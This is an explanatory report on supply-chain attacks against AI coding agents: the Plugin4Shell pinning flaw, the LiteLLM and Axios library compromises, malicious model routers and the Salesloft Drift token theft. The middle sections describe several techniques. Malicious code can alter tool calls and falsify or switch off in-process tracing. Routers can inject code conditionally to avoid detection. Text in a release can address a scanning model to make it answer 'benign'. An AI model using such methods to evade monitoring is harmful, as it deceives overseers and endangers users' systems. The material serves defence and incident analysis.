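Pinning should prevent a malicious update from reaching anyone who has not approved it. A reviewer inspects one version of a plugin, the marketplace records that version, and the agent installs exactly that version. On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR Security disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell in four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the approved version but never checked that they had received it, so they could install a different one.

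### What a pin refers to

A pin relies on a cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint that file-integrity monitors also use. Nobody should be able to find different data with the same hash, so anyone who knows a file's hash can check whether a copy from an untrusted source has been altered.

Git, the tool most programmers use to track versions of their code, stores each version as a commit. A commit is a snapshot of every file in the project, together with the author, date, description and a reference to the previous commit. Git names each commit by a hash of all this, usually 40 characters long, so changing one letter in one file produces a commit with a different name.

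A plugin marketplace is essentially a catalogue that lists where the agent can fetch each plugin, often a Git repository that the plugin's publisher controls. To pin a plugin, the marketplace adds the hash of the reviewed commit to the catalogue entry. The publisher can still change the repository, but the agent should keep installing the reviewed files. According to the technology site Digital Matters (2026), in *A Pinned Coding-Agent Plugin Is Not Always Pinned*, GitHub's Copilot documentation describes pinned installs as unaffected by later changes to the repository's branches.

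### The missing comparison

A branch is a label that points to a commit, and its owner can move it to another commit at any time. Git allows almost any name for a branch, including a 40-character string that looks like a commit hash. If a branch's name matches a commit's hash, Git's checkout command, which puts a chosen version's files on disk, picks the branch.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosure (Nevo, Granat and Hoffman, 2026) showed how a plugin's publisher could get other code installed as the approved version. The publisher names a branch after the pinned commit, points it at other code and makes it the repository's default. Claude Code, Codex or Copilot then requests the pinned commit from Git, receives the branch's code and reports that the approved version was installed successfully. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but a branch with a different special name could make it put other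 code on disk.

Plugin4Shell works without breaking the hash. The hash was a sound way to check the files, but the agents used it only to name what they were requesting. Researchers have found ways to make two files share a hash under SHA-1, the function Git normally uses, but the attack doesn't need them.

Let *p* be the pinned hash and *c* the hash of the commit that the agent has actually put on disk. The agent should continue only if

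*c* = *p*

and should otherwise cancel the installation. The agents checked only that Git had completed the request without an error. Constantin describes the fix as a single line that asks Git which commit is now on disk and compares it with the pin.

A marketplace can't make this comparison because *c* exists only on the user's machine, after the agent has fetched the files. When the marketplace's reviewers look up the pinned hash, they can find the harmless commit and correctly approve it. The marketplace could instead accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, which refuses branch names that look like commit hashes. AIR objects that this would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

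A marketplace could also copy each reviewed plugin into its own repository, where an outside publisher cannot create branches. This might explain how AIR can say both that no marketplace can fully fix the flaw and that it did not affect customers of AIR's own product, Air Marketplace.

### How far the attack could reach

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the unsafe checkout without any action by the user. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) quotes AIR's explanation that the swap reaches installed plugins once the marketplace changes the pin. An attacker would therefore submit a harmless new version, wait for the marketplace to approve it, and have the malicious branch ready under the new commit's name. New users, however,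 could receive the malicious code without any change to the pin.

The attacker also needs control of the plugin's repository, either as its original publisher or by taking it over. For three of the four agents, the repository has to be on a host that permits the branch name, such as Bitbucket or a self-hosted Git server. ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub said it blocks such names, and that the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. AIR's figure of "millions of agents affected" seems to describe how many people use the four products. The number who had a plugin from a host that allowed the attack must be smaller, perhaps much smaller, and Help Net Security doesn't estimate it.

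OpenAI introduced a review of new hooks in Codex before it fixed Plugin4Shell. A swapped plugin would also have gone through this review, unless the attacker changed only the script that an approved hook runs.

### Fixes and the evidence for them

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working exploits for all four agents and told the vendors in June. On 27 September, Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

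| Agent | Fix | Public evidence from the vendor | What rests on AIR's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June | None: the nine release notes cover other matters | That this version contains the fix, and that Anthropic confirmed it on 17 June |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" | That the fix works, which AIR verified on 12 August |
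| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub's statement about branch names on its own site | That Copilot is vulnerable when a plugin comes from another host |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June | That Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch the flaw |

The Codex entry is the best evidence from outside AIR, since OpenAI had no reason to add the check if Codex already made it. AIR has a commercial interest in what it reports. It sells a filtering product called Air Filter and runs Air Marketplace, which competes with the open marketplaces whose protection it says is broken. That interest is a reason to seek independent confirmation of the details, but it casts little doubt on the flaw itself, which anyone with an old version of Claude Code could test.

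Google advises users to move to Antigravity, which Help Net Security reports has no plugin pinning of the kind the attack relies on. Moving therefore removes the flaw, but it also leaves users without the protection that pins give against an ordinary malicious update.

The Hacker News reported on 18 September that Plugin4Shell had no CVE number and that none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Digital Matters found none either. Companies commonly rely on scanners that check installed software against lists of known vulnerabilities, and these scanners give no warning about unlisted flaws. Pillar Security made the same complaint in October about a separate flaw in the coding agent OpenCode, which the developer had fixed without a CVE number or an advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026). People who kept Claude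 Code up to date had the Plugin4Shell fix three months before the disclosure, but administrators who relied on the release notes would have seen no reason to update quickly.

Neither Help Net Security nor *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 26 October 2026) reports an attack on real users. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attack took place, because a successful one would have left records that looked normal.

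### What a monitor would have recorded

A background update happens outside the agent's conversation, so the session record would not show the swap. New instructions in a skill would later leave traces in the record because they reach the model, but a changed hook script might leave none.

A company's plugin inventory would have been misleading. The agent reported the approved hash, so the inventory would have matched the list of approved versions, but both entries came from the catalogue rather than the plugin's files. Operating system records would have shown Git connecting to the plugin's usual host, as it does in every update.

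Locally, only the files on disk could have shown that the agent was wrong. If the plugin's folder still contained its Git data, an investigator could use Git to identify the commit there and compare it with the pinned one, a check that the agents lacked. A file scanner might also detect that the code differed from the reviewed version if it had a trustworthy copy for comparison. The repository would have contained a default branch named like a commit hash, which has hardly any legitimate use, but the attacker could delete the branch after the update.

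### Whether it was the first

Supply chain attacks on AI agents predate Plugin4Shell. The postmark-mcp backdoor reached users through npm a year earlier, and the ClawHavoc skills reached them through ClawHub in January 2026. AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem" is therefore wrong as stated. AIR argues that earlier research targeted the model or the agent, not the distribution of add-ons.

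Defects in distribution were also public before September. This matters because AIR could reply that the earlier cases were attacks that abused registries open to anyone, whereas a vulnerability is a defect in how software works. In March, CraftedSignal (2026) described how, when a GitHub user changes their account name, someone else can register the old name and recreate the repository at its old address. A marketplace that still lists that address will then send users to the new owner's code. CraftedSignal counted 121 skills exposed in this way. In June, *skills registry threat models* (2026) argued more generally that skill registries inherit the threats that package managers have faced for a decade. AIR's own work on hijacked skills also came before Plugin4Shell.

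It is more plausible that Plugin4Shell was the first publicly known way around commit pinning to affect several major coding agents at once.

### The 925 hijacked skills

AIR's earlier research, which it calls SkillJacking, matters here because it concerns how an attacker might gain control of a trusted repository. AIR reports 925 hijacked skills, all already in use, and 134,000 affected agents. Control of each hijacked skill's repository had passed from its maintainer to someone else.

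AIR repeats these totals in the Plugin4Shell disclosure without explaining how it counted, and Help Net Security reports them without an explanation either. It is unclear who did the hijacking, because Help Net Security writes both that AIR "demonstrated" this kind of takeover and that it "found" skills that had been hijacked. If AIR took over the repositories as a test, the figures measure how many skills an attacker could have captured, but if other people did, they measure attacks that had already happened, which would be much more serious.

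The number of skills may also overstate the number of takeovers, because one repository can hold many skills. CraftedSignal's 121 exposed skills came from seven repositories, an average of about 17 each. AIR's figures imply about 145 agents per skill, but if AIR counted downloads or installs, as skills.sh does, its total would include repeated installs by the same person. The figures show that takeovers are a practical way to gain control of trusted plugins, but until AIR's method is clear, they are weak evidence of how many people have been harmed.

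### What pins, signatures, provenance and logs prove

Software publishers have other ways to show where code came from. Each gives evidence for a different claim.

| Evidence | What it proves if someone checks it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pin | These are the files in the commit that the reviewer approved | Whether the reviewer missed something |
| Publisher's signature | A holder of the publisher's key signed these files, and nobody has changed them since | Whether the publisher is honest and still the only holder of the key |
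| Build provenance | A named build system made this package from a named source | Whether the source is harmless and the build system sound |
| Transparency log | A public record of this release or signature exists, and nobody can quietly remove it | Whether anyone has looked at the record |

A signature would have stopped the version of the Plugin4Shell attack in which someone takes over a repository without obtaining the publisher's signing key, because the attacker could not have signed the replacement code. A malicious publisher, or someone who had stolen the publisher's credentials, could still have signed it.

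Build provenance, a record of how a package was built, matters when the package that users install differs from the source that people read. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for these records. Its first build level requires a package to come with a provenance record. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and the third requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build's own steps. The postmark-mcp attacker could have obtained a truthful record, but it would have listed his repository instead of Postmark's. It would have helped only users who knew which repository to expect and compared the two. An agent that checked only that a provenance record existed would repeat the mistake in Plugin4Shell.

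Provenance also depends on the build system. Thompson's corrupted compiler could have come with a signed statement that correctly named the clean source, because the statement would not describe what the compiler added. A plugin made of text and scripts copied straight from Git may have no build at all, and a checked pin already connects its installed files to the source.

Sigstore is a set of free tools for signing software without keeping a long-lived key. It issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes and tied to an identity, such as an email address or an automated build job. It then records the signature in a transparency log. The log hashes its entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is present, the log supplies only the hashes along the path to the top, about 30 for a billion entries. It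 can also prove that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one.

A log can't prevent an attack by itself, but an attacker has to leave a trace in it, so a publisher who watches the log can discover a release they never made. It would have helped against Plugin4Shell only if the agents had refused any plugin without a log entry and someone had noticed the unexpected entry.

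None of these methods shows that approved code is harmless, and reviewers have poor tools for judging that. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) describes an experiment at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology with 1,613 malicious skills. The researchers hid each skill's harmful part in a folder that scanners skip and had the agent rebuild it later. This got past every scanner more than 90% of the time. A marketplace that approved such a skill would then pin it, and everyone who installed it would get the malware. The researchers caught 87% of real malicious skills by running skills in a sandbox and watching their behaviour.

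The evidence also covers only what was in the package. As with postmark-mcp's libraries, pinning a skill does not by itself fix the versions of the packages it requires, which can come from npm, PyPI and several other registries at once, as *skills registry threat models* points out.

AIR exploited a similar gap in June 2026 with a test skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and by AIR's own count it reached 26,000 agents. AIR then changed the content at the address. The skill's file did not need to change, so its hash would have matched the pin before and after the switch. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the skill's submission and review through public GitHub records.

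## The Trivy, LiteLLM and Axios library compromises

On 24 March 2026, the code editor Cursor started an MCP server on an engineer's laptop. The installer fetched the newest version of LiteLLM, a library that connects agents to model providers, because no version was pinned. Attackers had uploaded that version to PyPI six minutes earlier, using the project's real name and publishing credentials. It contained malware for stealing passwords and keys.

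### Two weeks in March

The attackers began with Trivy, which scans software for security flaws. Many projects run it on a build server, which automatically tests and publishes their releases and often holds the passwords for doing so. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP altered Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made step for adding the scanner to a build, so that it stole credentials from the builds that ran it. *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (2026), by Joe Desimone of the security company Elastic, describes what followed.

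| Date | Component | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy's GitHub Action | Stole credentials from build servers |
| 24 March | LiteLLM, on PyPI | Published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 with code that stole credentials |
| 27 March | Telnyx, a telephony SDK on PyPI | Published versions with malware hidden in audio files |
| 30 March (date of Elastic's alert) | Axios, on npm | Took over a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions |

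Datadog Security Labs reports that TeamPCP also moved through npm, the internal GitHub of Trivy's developer Aqua Security, and the security company Checkmarx before reaching PyPI.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer say the company ran an unpinned copy of Trivy on the build service CircleCI (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Every build step shared one environment, which contained the long-lived passwords for publishing to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff blame the theft of LiteLLM's credentials on a compromised Trivy "package" and do not mention the GitHub Action, so exactly how the Trivy compromise led to the LiteLLM compromise is unclear.

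The Axios compromise was a separate attack. Desimone says researchers presume that North Korean state hackers carried it out. JavaScript programs use Axios to send web requests. The attackers added a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, without changing Axios's own code. The dependency's installation script put malware on Windows, macOS and Linux machines.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that this malware also reached machines that ran OpenClaw. It says the endpoint tool OneSEC detected traces of the malicious code, and it cites a discussion on Axios's GitHub page. The account is secondhand and gives no number of affected deployments, so the link to OpenClaw is plausible but thinly documented.

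### What passes through LiteLLM

LiteLLM gives developers one interface for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure, AWS and others. It was downloaded 95 million times in a month, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). Developers can load it into an agent's process as an SDK or run it as a gateway, a separate server that many agents send their requests to.

A gateway such as LiteLLM needs a key for every provider it uses. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* calls it a "credential aggregator by design". The article also lists agent frameworks that install LiteLLM as a dependency, including CrewAI, Browser-Use and OpenHands, so a team can have LiteLLM installed without having chosen it.

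A gateway is also a convenient place to monitor agents, because every prompt and reply passes through it in readable form. A company with 20 agents can log all their model traffic there. Attackers who control the gateway can alter both the replies the agents act on and the logs used to monitor them.

The attackers put their code in the gateway's program file, `proxy_server.py`, in both malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these versions did not reach customers who ran the official gateway image, because the image pins its dependencies. A team that installed the gateway directly from PyPI that day could have received the malicious file.

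### When the code ran and for how long

Published accounts give three different triggers for the LiteLLM malware. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), it runs when the package is installed. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) states that it runs when a program imports any module of the library. FutureSearch, whose engineer reported the attack, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it runs every time Python starts.

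Much of the disagreement comes from a difference between the two versions. In 1.82.7, the malware was only in the gateway's file, so it ran only if a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file, which Python processes whenever it starts, so any Python program in the same environment would run the malware, even one that never used LiteLLM. PyPI's "on install" may be shorthand, since the malware would have run the next time Python started after 1.82.8 was installed.

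The accounts also disagree about how long the versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which ends at about 13:11. Evidence from FutureSearch supports PyPI's figure. At 11:58, more than an hour after both uploads, its engineer downloaded 1.82.8 from PyPI again, into an isolated container, and found the malicious file. LiteLLM is more cautious in its advice than in its estimate, and says anyone who installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 without pinning the version may be affected.

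Much of the gap between the download counts comes from the different periods they cover. Daniel Hnyk of FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes (reported by Willison, 2026), while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole exposure period. Both figures count downloads, not victims. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest. FutureSearch (2026) found that 88% of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions.

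### The crash that exposed the malware

Callum McMahon, the FutureSearch engineer, noticed the attack because his laptop became very slow, with about 11,000 Python processes running. These came from a bug in the malware, whose `.pth` file started a second Python process to steal data. That process also read the `.pth` file when it started, so it launched a third, and so on until the machine was unusable.

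FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) contains a timeline and the full record of the investigation. Cursor installed LiteLLM at 10:58, and McMahon forced a restart at 11:09. At 11:13 he asked Claude Code to find out what had happened.

Claude Code first told McMahon that this was "not malware". The processes were running Python code encoded as a string of letters and digits, and Claude Code said that coding agents pass code to Python in the same way. It attributed the processes to an agent stuck in a loop, and later to an update to Cursor. McMahon kept asking. He had photographed the process list with his phone, and a search of his installed tools for the encoded text found the `.pth` file at 11:40. He emailed PyPI at 11:58, which matches the time of PyPI's first report.

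| Record on or about the laptop | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's session logs | Nothing between 09:43 and 11:08, when the infection happened |
| Cursor's log | The download of LiteLLM at 10:58, while starting an MCP server |
| Process list | Thousands of Python processes running encoded text |
| Installed files | The malicious `.pth` file, and an empty file where the malware had tried to install a permanent backdoor |
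| The package's own file list | The `.pth` file and its hash, so it had arrived with the package |
| LiteLLM's GitHub page | No release matching version 1.82.8 |

The session logs were empty because no agent had acted. Cursor's log showed where the library came from but not that it was harmful. The process list showed that something was wrong, but a person or a model could still mistake the activity for an agent's ordinary work.

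Without the bug that caused the crash, someone would probably have found the LiteLLM malware later, after more downloads. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody would have noticed the theft if the attackers had written better code. The LiteLLM timeline partly supports this. Version 1.82.7, which had no `.pth` file, went online first, but FutureSearch added it to its warning only at 12:30, after the crash had made people look. However, PyPI received its first report about Telnyx within 1 hour 45 minutes, and no account of that attack describes a crash, although researchers were by then watching for TeamPCP's next release.

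Attackers could also interfere with public warnings. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Proulx, 2026) reports that the attackers used a compromised GitHub account to close the public report on LiteLLM's page. Anyone who checked the page to verify the warning would have found it marked "not planned". FutureSearch also saw hundreds of bots fill the discussion with spam.

### Tracing from inside the same process

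Developers often monitor an agent with a tracing library, which they load into the agent's process to record model calls and tool calls. The library commonly replaces the function that sends a request with a wrapper that records the request, calls the original function, records the reply and returns it to the agent. Python lets any code in a process replace functions like this, so malicious code can add a wrapper too.

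The contents of the trace then depend on where the malicious wrapper sits. Suppose the model replies with a harmless command and the malicious code swaps in a harmful one. If the swap happens before the tracing library receives the reply, the trace records the harmful command as the model's reply, and the agent runs it. If the swap happens afterwards, the trace records the harmless command while the agent runs the harmful one. Because the malicious code shares memory with the tracing library, it could also switch tracing off or send false entries with the library's credentials.

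Loading the tracing library first would not help, because code in a `.pth` file runs as Python starts, before the agent's program has loaded anything. Such a trace fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran in a separate process and called no model, so even an intact tracing library would not have recorded it. To check whether the process that produced a trace was itself compromised, an investigator has to compare the trace with a record made elsewhere, such as the model provider's log of the replies it sent.

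### What the attackers took and what they could have changed

The LiteLLM malware collected login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain with no connection to LiteLLM. On Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, it read all the stored secrets it could reach and tried to install a backdoor on every machine.

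McMahon had the whole script printed without running it, and neither his account nor the others describe any code that altered prompts, tool calls or logs. This is fairly good evidence that the published malware only stole data and maintained access, but weaker evidence about what happened afterwards, because OSV notes that the backdoor contacted a server for further instructions.

The attackers could have done much more than steal keys. Code in the gateway's process could have changed an agent's request before forwarding it, added a tool call to a reply, or removed both changes from the log. They may have preferred theft because they could expect PyPI to remove the malicious versions within hours, whereas stolen keys work until someone revokes them. TeamPCP had already used one set of stolen keys to publish LiteLLM's malicious versions.

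### Model routers that alter replies

Some intermediaries alter tool calls. A model router forwards an agent's requests to model providers, often at a lower price. It does the same job as a LiteLLM gateway but belongs to a third party. Encryption protects each connection, but the router has to decrypt a request to forward it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities.

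| What the routers did | Routers, of 428 |
|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into replies | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Injected it only under certain conditions, to avoid detection | 2 of those 9 |
| Used AWS credentials that the researchers had planted | 17 |
| Emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had planted | 1 |

The planted credentials gave no access to anything valuable and had no legitimate use, so any use of one meant that someone had read it in transit. An ordinary user would have had no such signal. A router can copy a password from a prompt and still return a correct answer, leaving the same session record as a router that copies nothing.

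Injected code leaves more evidence because the altered tool call reaches the harness as part of the model's reply. The session record therefore contains the call, and a monitor could flag a dangerous command, but it would attribute the command to the model. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out, an agent cannot distinguish a response altered by a router from the provider's original. If the router changed only the package name in an installation command, the call might look routine.

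Liu and colleagues also studied how an honest router could expose its customers. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and other people used it to generate 100 million tokens. They then ran badly secured relays as decoys, which handled 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking the user. A router that saves money by using a leaked key or someone else's relay exposes its customers' traffic to whoever controls that key or relay.

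These counts cover routers and do not show how many victims there were. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes that the measurement did not follow the agents that received manipulated replies. It also says that lists of permitted commands and reviews by a second model both rely on the agent having received what the provider sent.

Liu and colleagues tested defences on the user's side, including a policy gate that refuses any tool call its rules don't permit. Crosley, in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, reports that the gate blocked every injection in Liu's benchmark with 1.0% false alarms, but an attacker who knew the rules got past it every time. Another defence, a screen for unusual replies, flagged 89.0% of plain injections.

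In a later test, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sent ordinary coding and set-up requests to 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no cases of code injection in 3,332 responses. This hardly conflicts with the earlier result, because if 9 in 428 relays injected code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also chose services with English websites and ordinary card or PayPal payments. Their requests contained no credentials and ran no tools, so the test would have missed a relay that injected code only when it detected a valuable target.

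The researchers did find other discrepancies. Four relays returned tool calls when the request had disabled tools, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for the same request. These relays may have added instructions or reported false counts, and a customer cannot tell which. A harness can at least refuse calls to tools it has disabled, regardless of where the calls came from.

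### Comparing each release with the last

Desimone built a detector for compromised libraries on Friday 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM attack. It works in six steps.

1. It checks PyPI and npm for new releases.
2. It keeps only those belonging to the 15,000 most downloaded packages.
3. It downloads the new version and the previous one without installing either, so none of their code runs.
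4. It lists the differences between them.
5. It gives the list to a language model and asks whether the change is malicious.
6. If the answer is yes, it sends an alert to Elastic's chat.

The model was Cursor's Composer 2, which is fast and cheap, and it had permission to read the differences but not to change anything. Desimone told it to look for signs such as encoded text, unexpected network calls and scripts that run on installation. He refined the instructions using that day's Telnyx release, in which TeamPCP had added 74 malicious lines to one file.

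The detector ran over the weekend and classified every release as benign. On Monday night it flagged Axios 0.30.4. His account of that night gives no clock times, so the delay between the release and the detector's alert is unknown. Elastic's endpoint product had already raised alerts on a machine that had installed Axios, and a team was responding, but nobody knew how the machine had become infected until the detector's alert revealed the cause.

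Desimone tried to report the malware to npm, but his email to its security address bounced and its reporting form returned an error. He opened an issue on Axios's page, then published everything he had on social media because he had decided that coordinating privately was wrong while the malware was still spreading.

He says only that the running cost is low. The system fitted on his laptop because it used a cheap model and checked only the most popular packages, which still published dozens of releases an hour. It had raised no false alarms, which he found strange. He attributed this partly to his instruction to report only high-confidence cases, and he also suspected overfitting. His evidence is one attack that he used to write the instructions, one weekend of harmless releases and one new attack, which is too little to estimate how often the detector would miss attacks.

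Its design leaves several gaps, and the earlier cases illustrate them:

- Unpopular packages are outside the list. Postmark-mcp had fewer than 2,000 downloads in total.
- A package that is malicious from its first version has no earlier release to compare.
- Skills, Git-hosted plugins and remote MCP servers are not on PyPI or npm. The Paperclip skills, for instance, changed on GitHub.
- Malware fetched from the internet after installation does not appear in the differences, though the code that fetches it might.
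- Text in the new release could address the model and persuade it to answer "benign". Read-only access prevents the model from doing damage but does not make its answer reliable.

The detector nearly missed the Axios compromise because of one of these gaps. The malware was in a new package, plain-crypto-js, and the detector could catch it only because Axios, a popular package, had suddenly started to depend on it. If the attackers had instead taken over an obscure library that Axios already used, Axios's own files would not have changed.

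An alert also comes too late for anyone who installs a release immediately, as happened on McMahon's laptop. Desimone therefore recommends a "soak time" before accepting updates. PyPI also recommends waiting, which it calls a "dependency cooldown", and gives three days as an example. Three days would have been long enough to avoid the malicious releases of LiteLLM and Telnyx, the latter of which PyPI quarantined 3 hours 42 minutes after upload. It would not have been long enough for the Paperclip skills, which stayed malicious for three weeks. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them.

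A cooldown works only if someone examines the release in the meantime. McMahon's discovery depended on an early victim, whereas a detector that compares releases can find an attack before anyone installs it. If most users adopted cooldowns, there would be fewer early victims to report attacks, and such detectors would matter more.

### Whether agents notice bad packages

An agent that installs software could inspect it first. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested this with 12 kinds of attack. Each attack changed only a project's documentation or set-up files to point to a bad package. The researchers told the agent to read the files, install everything and check that it worked, without mentioning security.

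The tests covered nine combinations of model and harness, using seven models and four harnesses (Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor). An agent "caught" an attack only if it avoided or flagged the package before installing it. The table shows how many combinations did so in more than half of their runs.

| Attack | Combinations that usually caught it, of 9 |
|---|---|
| Obviously misspelt package name | 9 |
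| Plausible variant, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 8 |
| Advice in an error message to install another package | 9 |
| Extra registry that offers a higher version of a familiar package | 5 |
| Untrusted registry at a public web address | 3 |
| Untrusted registry address hidden in a requirements file | 2 |
| Untrusted registry on the local machine | 1 |
| Version with a publicly known vulnerability | 0 |

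Bagmar and Saraf conclude that agents are good at spotting bad names but miss bad sources "almost everywhere". "Almost everywhere" is slightly too strong, since five combinations reliably caught one of the source attacks, but the difference between the two is clear.

The agents often noticed the problem too late. They installed a package with a bad name in 91 runs, and in 68 of those they flagged the problem afterwards, when the package's code could already have run. By the time a session monitor found the warning in the record, the machine might already be compromised.

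The same model could succeed in one harness and fail in another. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the local registry in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI, where it caught the public registry in all 10 runs, than in Claude Code, where it never did. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first difference to Claude Code pausing before it runs a command, and the second to security guidance in Copilot's instructions. In its successful runs, Opus downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it, and found code that collected keys and sent them away.

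Adding a security warning to the request helped only with the danger it named. A warning about names and sources raised detection of the hidden registry from zero to 93% across three Codex models. The same models had caught it in 9 of 30 runs without a warning in the main test, so the true gain is probably smaller, though still large. That warning did not improve detection of vulnerable versions, but one about versions raised Sonnet's detection from 2 of 10 runs to all 10. Bagmar and Saraf also built a fixed check that verifies name, source and version before installation, and they report that it closes most of the gap.

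None of this would have caught the compromised versions of LiteLLM or Axios in the hours after their release. Their names were correct, they came from the official registries, and no public list yet recorded a problem with them. An agent would have had to unpack a familiar library and read its code with no reason to suspect it, and the study did not test whether agents do this. On McMahon's laptop, Cursor ran the installer while reconnecting to an MCP server, without a model deciding to install anything, so only a rule in the installer itself, such as a three-day wait, could have refused the new version.

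## Stolen permissions in the Salesloft Drift breach

The LiteLLM malware ran on the victims' own machines, but attackers can use a stolen key from anywhere. In August 2025, attackers stole the permissions that many companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, and used them to copy the companies' customer records. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. The attackers queried Salesforce directly, so they didn't need to send Drift a message.

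### How an agent gets permission through OAuth

These connections use OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without receiving the user's password. The usual process has six steps, shown here with Drift and Salesforce.

1. An administrator chooses to connect Salesforce, and Drift sends the administrator's browser to Salesforce.
2. Salesforce asks the administrator to log in, with a second factor such as a phone code if the company requires one.
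3. Salesforce lists the scopes that Drift has requested, meaning the kinds of access it wants, and the administrator consents.
4. Salesforce sends the browser back to Drift with a one-time code.
5. Drift's server exchanges this code, along with a secret that identifies Drift, for an access token and a refresh token.
6. Drift sends the access token with each request to Salesforce. When the token expires, Drift uses the refresh token to get another without involving the administrator.

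The password and second factor matter only in step 2. After that, Salesforce checks the token. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) makes this point about a different group, which phoned employees and tricked them into approving a malicious application. Once an employee had approved it, password resets and login monitoring offered little protection.

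Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who has one can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). Salesforce therefore can't tell from the token whether a request comes from Drift or from someone who copied Drift's token.

A refresh token is usually harder to misuse because the service also requires the application's secret. The attackers took both kinds of token, according to The Hacker News (2025). Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated for Salesloft, found that the attackers had also copied secrets stored in environment variables. Its public summary doesn't say whether Drift's OAuth secret was among them.

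### From a GitHub account to hundreds of companies

The timeline below combines Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, an account by Cloudflare (2025), which was affected by the breach, and *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Google's threat-intelligence group (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
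| March to June | Attackers use Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows |
| Later, on an unpublished date | They enter Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud service AWS and take customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8–18 August | They use the tokens to query customers' Salesforce data |
| 9 August | They use tokens from Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
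| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report |
| 28 August | Google extends its warning to every service connected to Drift, and Salesforce disables all Salesloft integrations |
| 5–16 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

In early September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account. Mandiant later wrote in a summary that the attackers used Salesloft's personal access tokens for GitHub, but did not say where they found the tokens. Personal access tokens are also bearer credentials, so both stages of the attack depended on tokens that anyone holding them could use.

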